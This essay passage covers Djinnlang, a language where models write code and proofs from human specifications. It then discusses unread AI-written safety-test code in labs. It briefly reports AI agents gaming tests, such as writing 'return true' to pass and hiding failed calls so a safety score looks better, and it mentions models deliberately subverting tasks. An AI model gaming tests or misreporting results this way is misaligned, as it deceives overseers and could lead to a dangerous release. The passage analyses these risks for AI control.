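Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, try to make the compiler comparison literally true. In their language, people write only specifications, and a model supplies the code and proofs. Each ordinary function must also meet an unambiguity condition. If $q(x, o)$ means that the specification allows output $o$ for input $x$, then for every valid input

$$q(x, o_1) \land q(x, o_2) \implies o_1 = o_2$$

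so no two different outputs can both be acceptable. The weak specification of the largest fee fails this condition because it allows 5, 3 and 7. The corrected one passes. If two results both satisfy it, each is one of the fees and neither is larger than the other, so they must be equal.

This restores much of what the comparison lacked. The input has a defined meaning, the proof provides a rule for correctness, and a team can regenerate the code without changing its results. But an unambiguous specification can still be wrong. For example, changing `<=` to `>=` in the added line would define the smallest fee.

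Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each completed all the proofs for three programs: a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Reading the specifications instead of the code didn't always mean reading less:

| Program | Lines of specification | First version by Claude | First version by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 303 lines of code | 76 lines of code |
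| File compressor | 81 | 448 lines of code | 72 lines of code |
| Interpreter | 166 | 257 lines of code | 187 lines of code |

The specification for Djinnlang's own translator was 4,088 lines long, nearly as long as its 4,715-line implementation. Henniger and colleagues repeated themselves on purpose, because a contradiction between two statements stops the program from compiling. Such contradictions exposed four mistakes in the draft specification during work on the translator.

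The proofs also don't cover speed or memory. GPT's first compressor was verified but crashed on all three performance tests. After one round of optimisation it took 25.6 seconds to compress a 4-megabyte text, while Claude's took 0.6. A proof about the balance function could rule out storing a zero after a failed call, but it wouldn't show that processing 1,000 customers takes 205 seconds.

Finally, someone has to trust the verifier and everything around it. Yang and colleagues found bugs even in CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, though only in its unverified parts. Henniger and colleagues admit that a bug in the verifier would leave people relying on a model that nobody supervises.

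### Code inside AI laboratories

The stakes are different when the unread code trains an AI model or tests whether it is safe. The laboratories' public statements don't make clear how much of this code people read. Anthropic says people approved the work that Claude "led" in August 2026, but they may not have read the code. Lopopolo says human review is optional, but he is describing an internal application, and he warns against assuming that its agents could work as independently elsewhere. His post therefore doesn't show how OpenAI reviews its training or safety code.

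Suppose an agent writes a script that sends 1,000 dangerous requests to a new model and counts how many it answers. Like the balance function, the script catches every error, and it records a failed call as a refusal. If the model would answer 5% of the requests but 200 calls fail at random, the script will report

$$\frac{800 \times 0.05}{1{,}000} = 4\%$$

If the safety-test script has the wrong address for the model, every call will fail and the model will get a perfect score. A bank customer whose balance drops to zero will complain, but nobody outside the laboratory would notice that a safety score is too good, and the people inside may be pleased with it.

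AI-generated code also raises the question of intent, which compiler output usually doesn't. Henniger and colleagues note that a model might deliberately subvert its task, a possibility that safety researchers increasingly refuse to rule out. They present their method as a form of AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it works against its developers. Agents can also cause trouble without deliberate sabotage. StrongDM's agents wrote `return true` because it passed the tests, and an agent trying to get its safety script to run without errors has a similar reason to hide failed calls.

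A formal specification could require the script to report failed calls separately, and a verifier could check that it does. But a verifier couldn't check whether the script identifies dangerous answers correctly, because "dangerous" has no formal definition. A person would have to read some of the answers and check how the script classified them. Reading the script would also be worth the time, since it might be only a few dozen lines long and take minutes to read, while a wrong score could lead to the release of a dangerous model.
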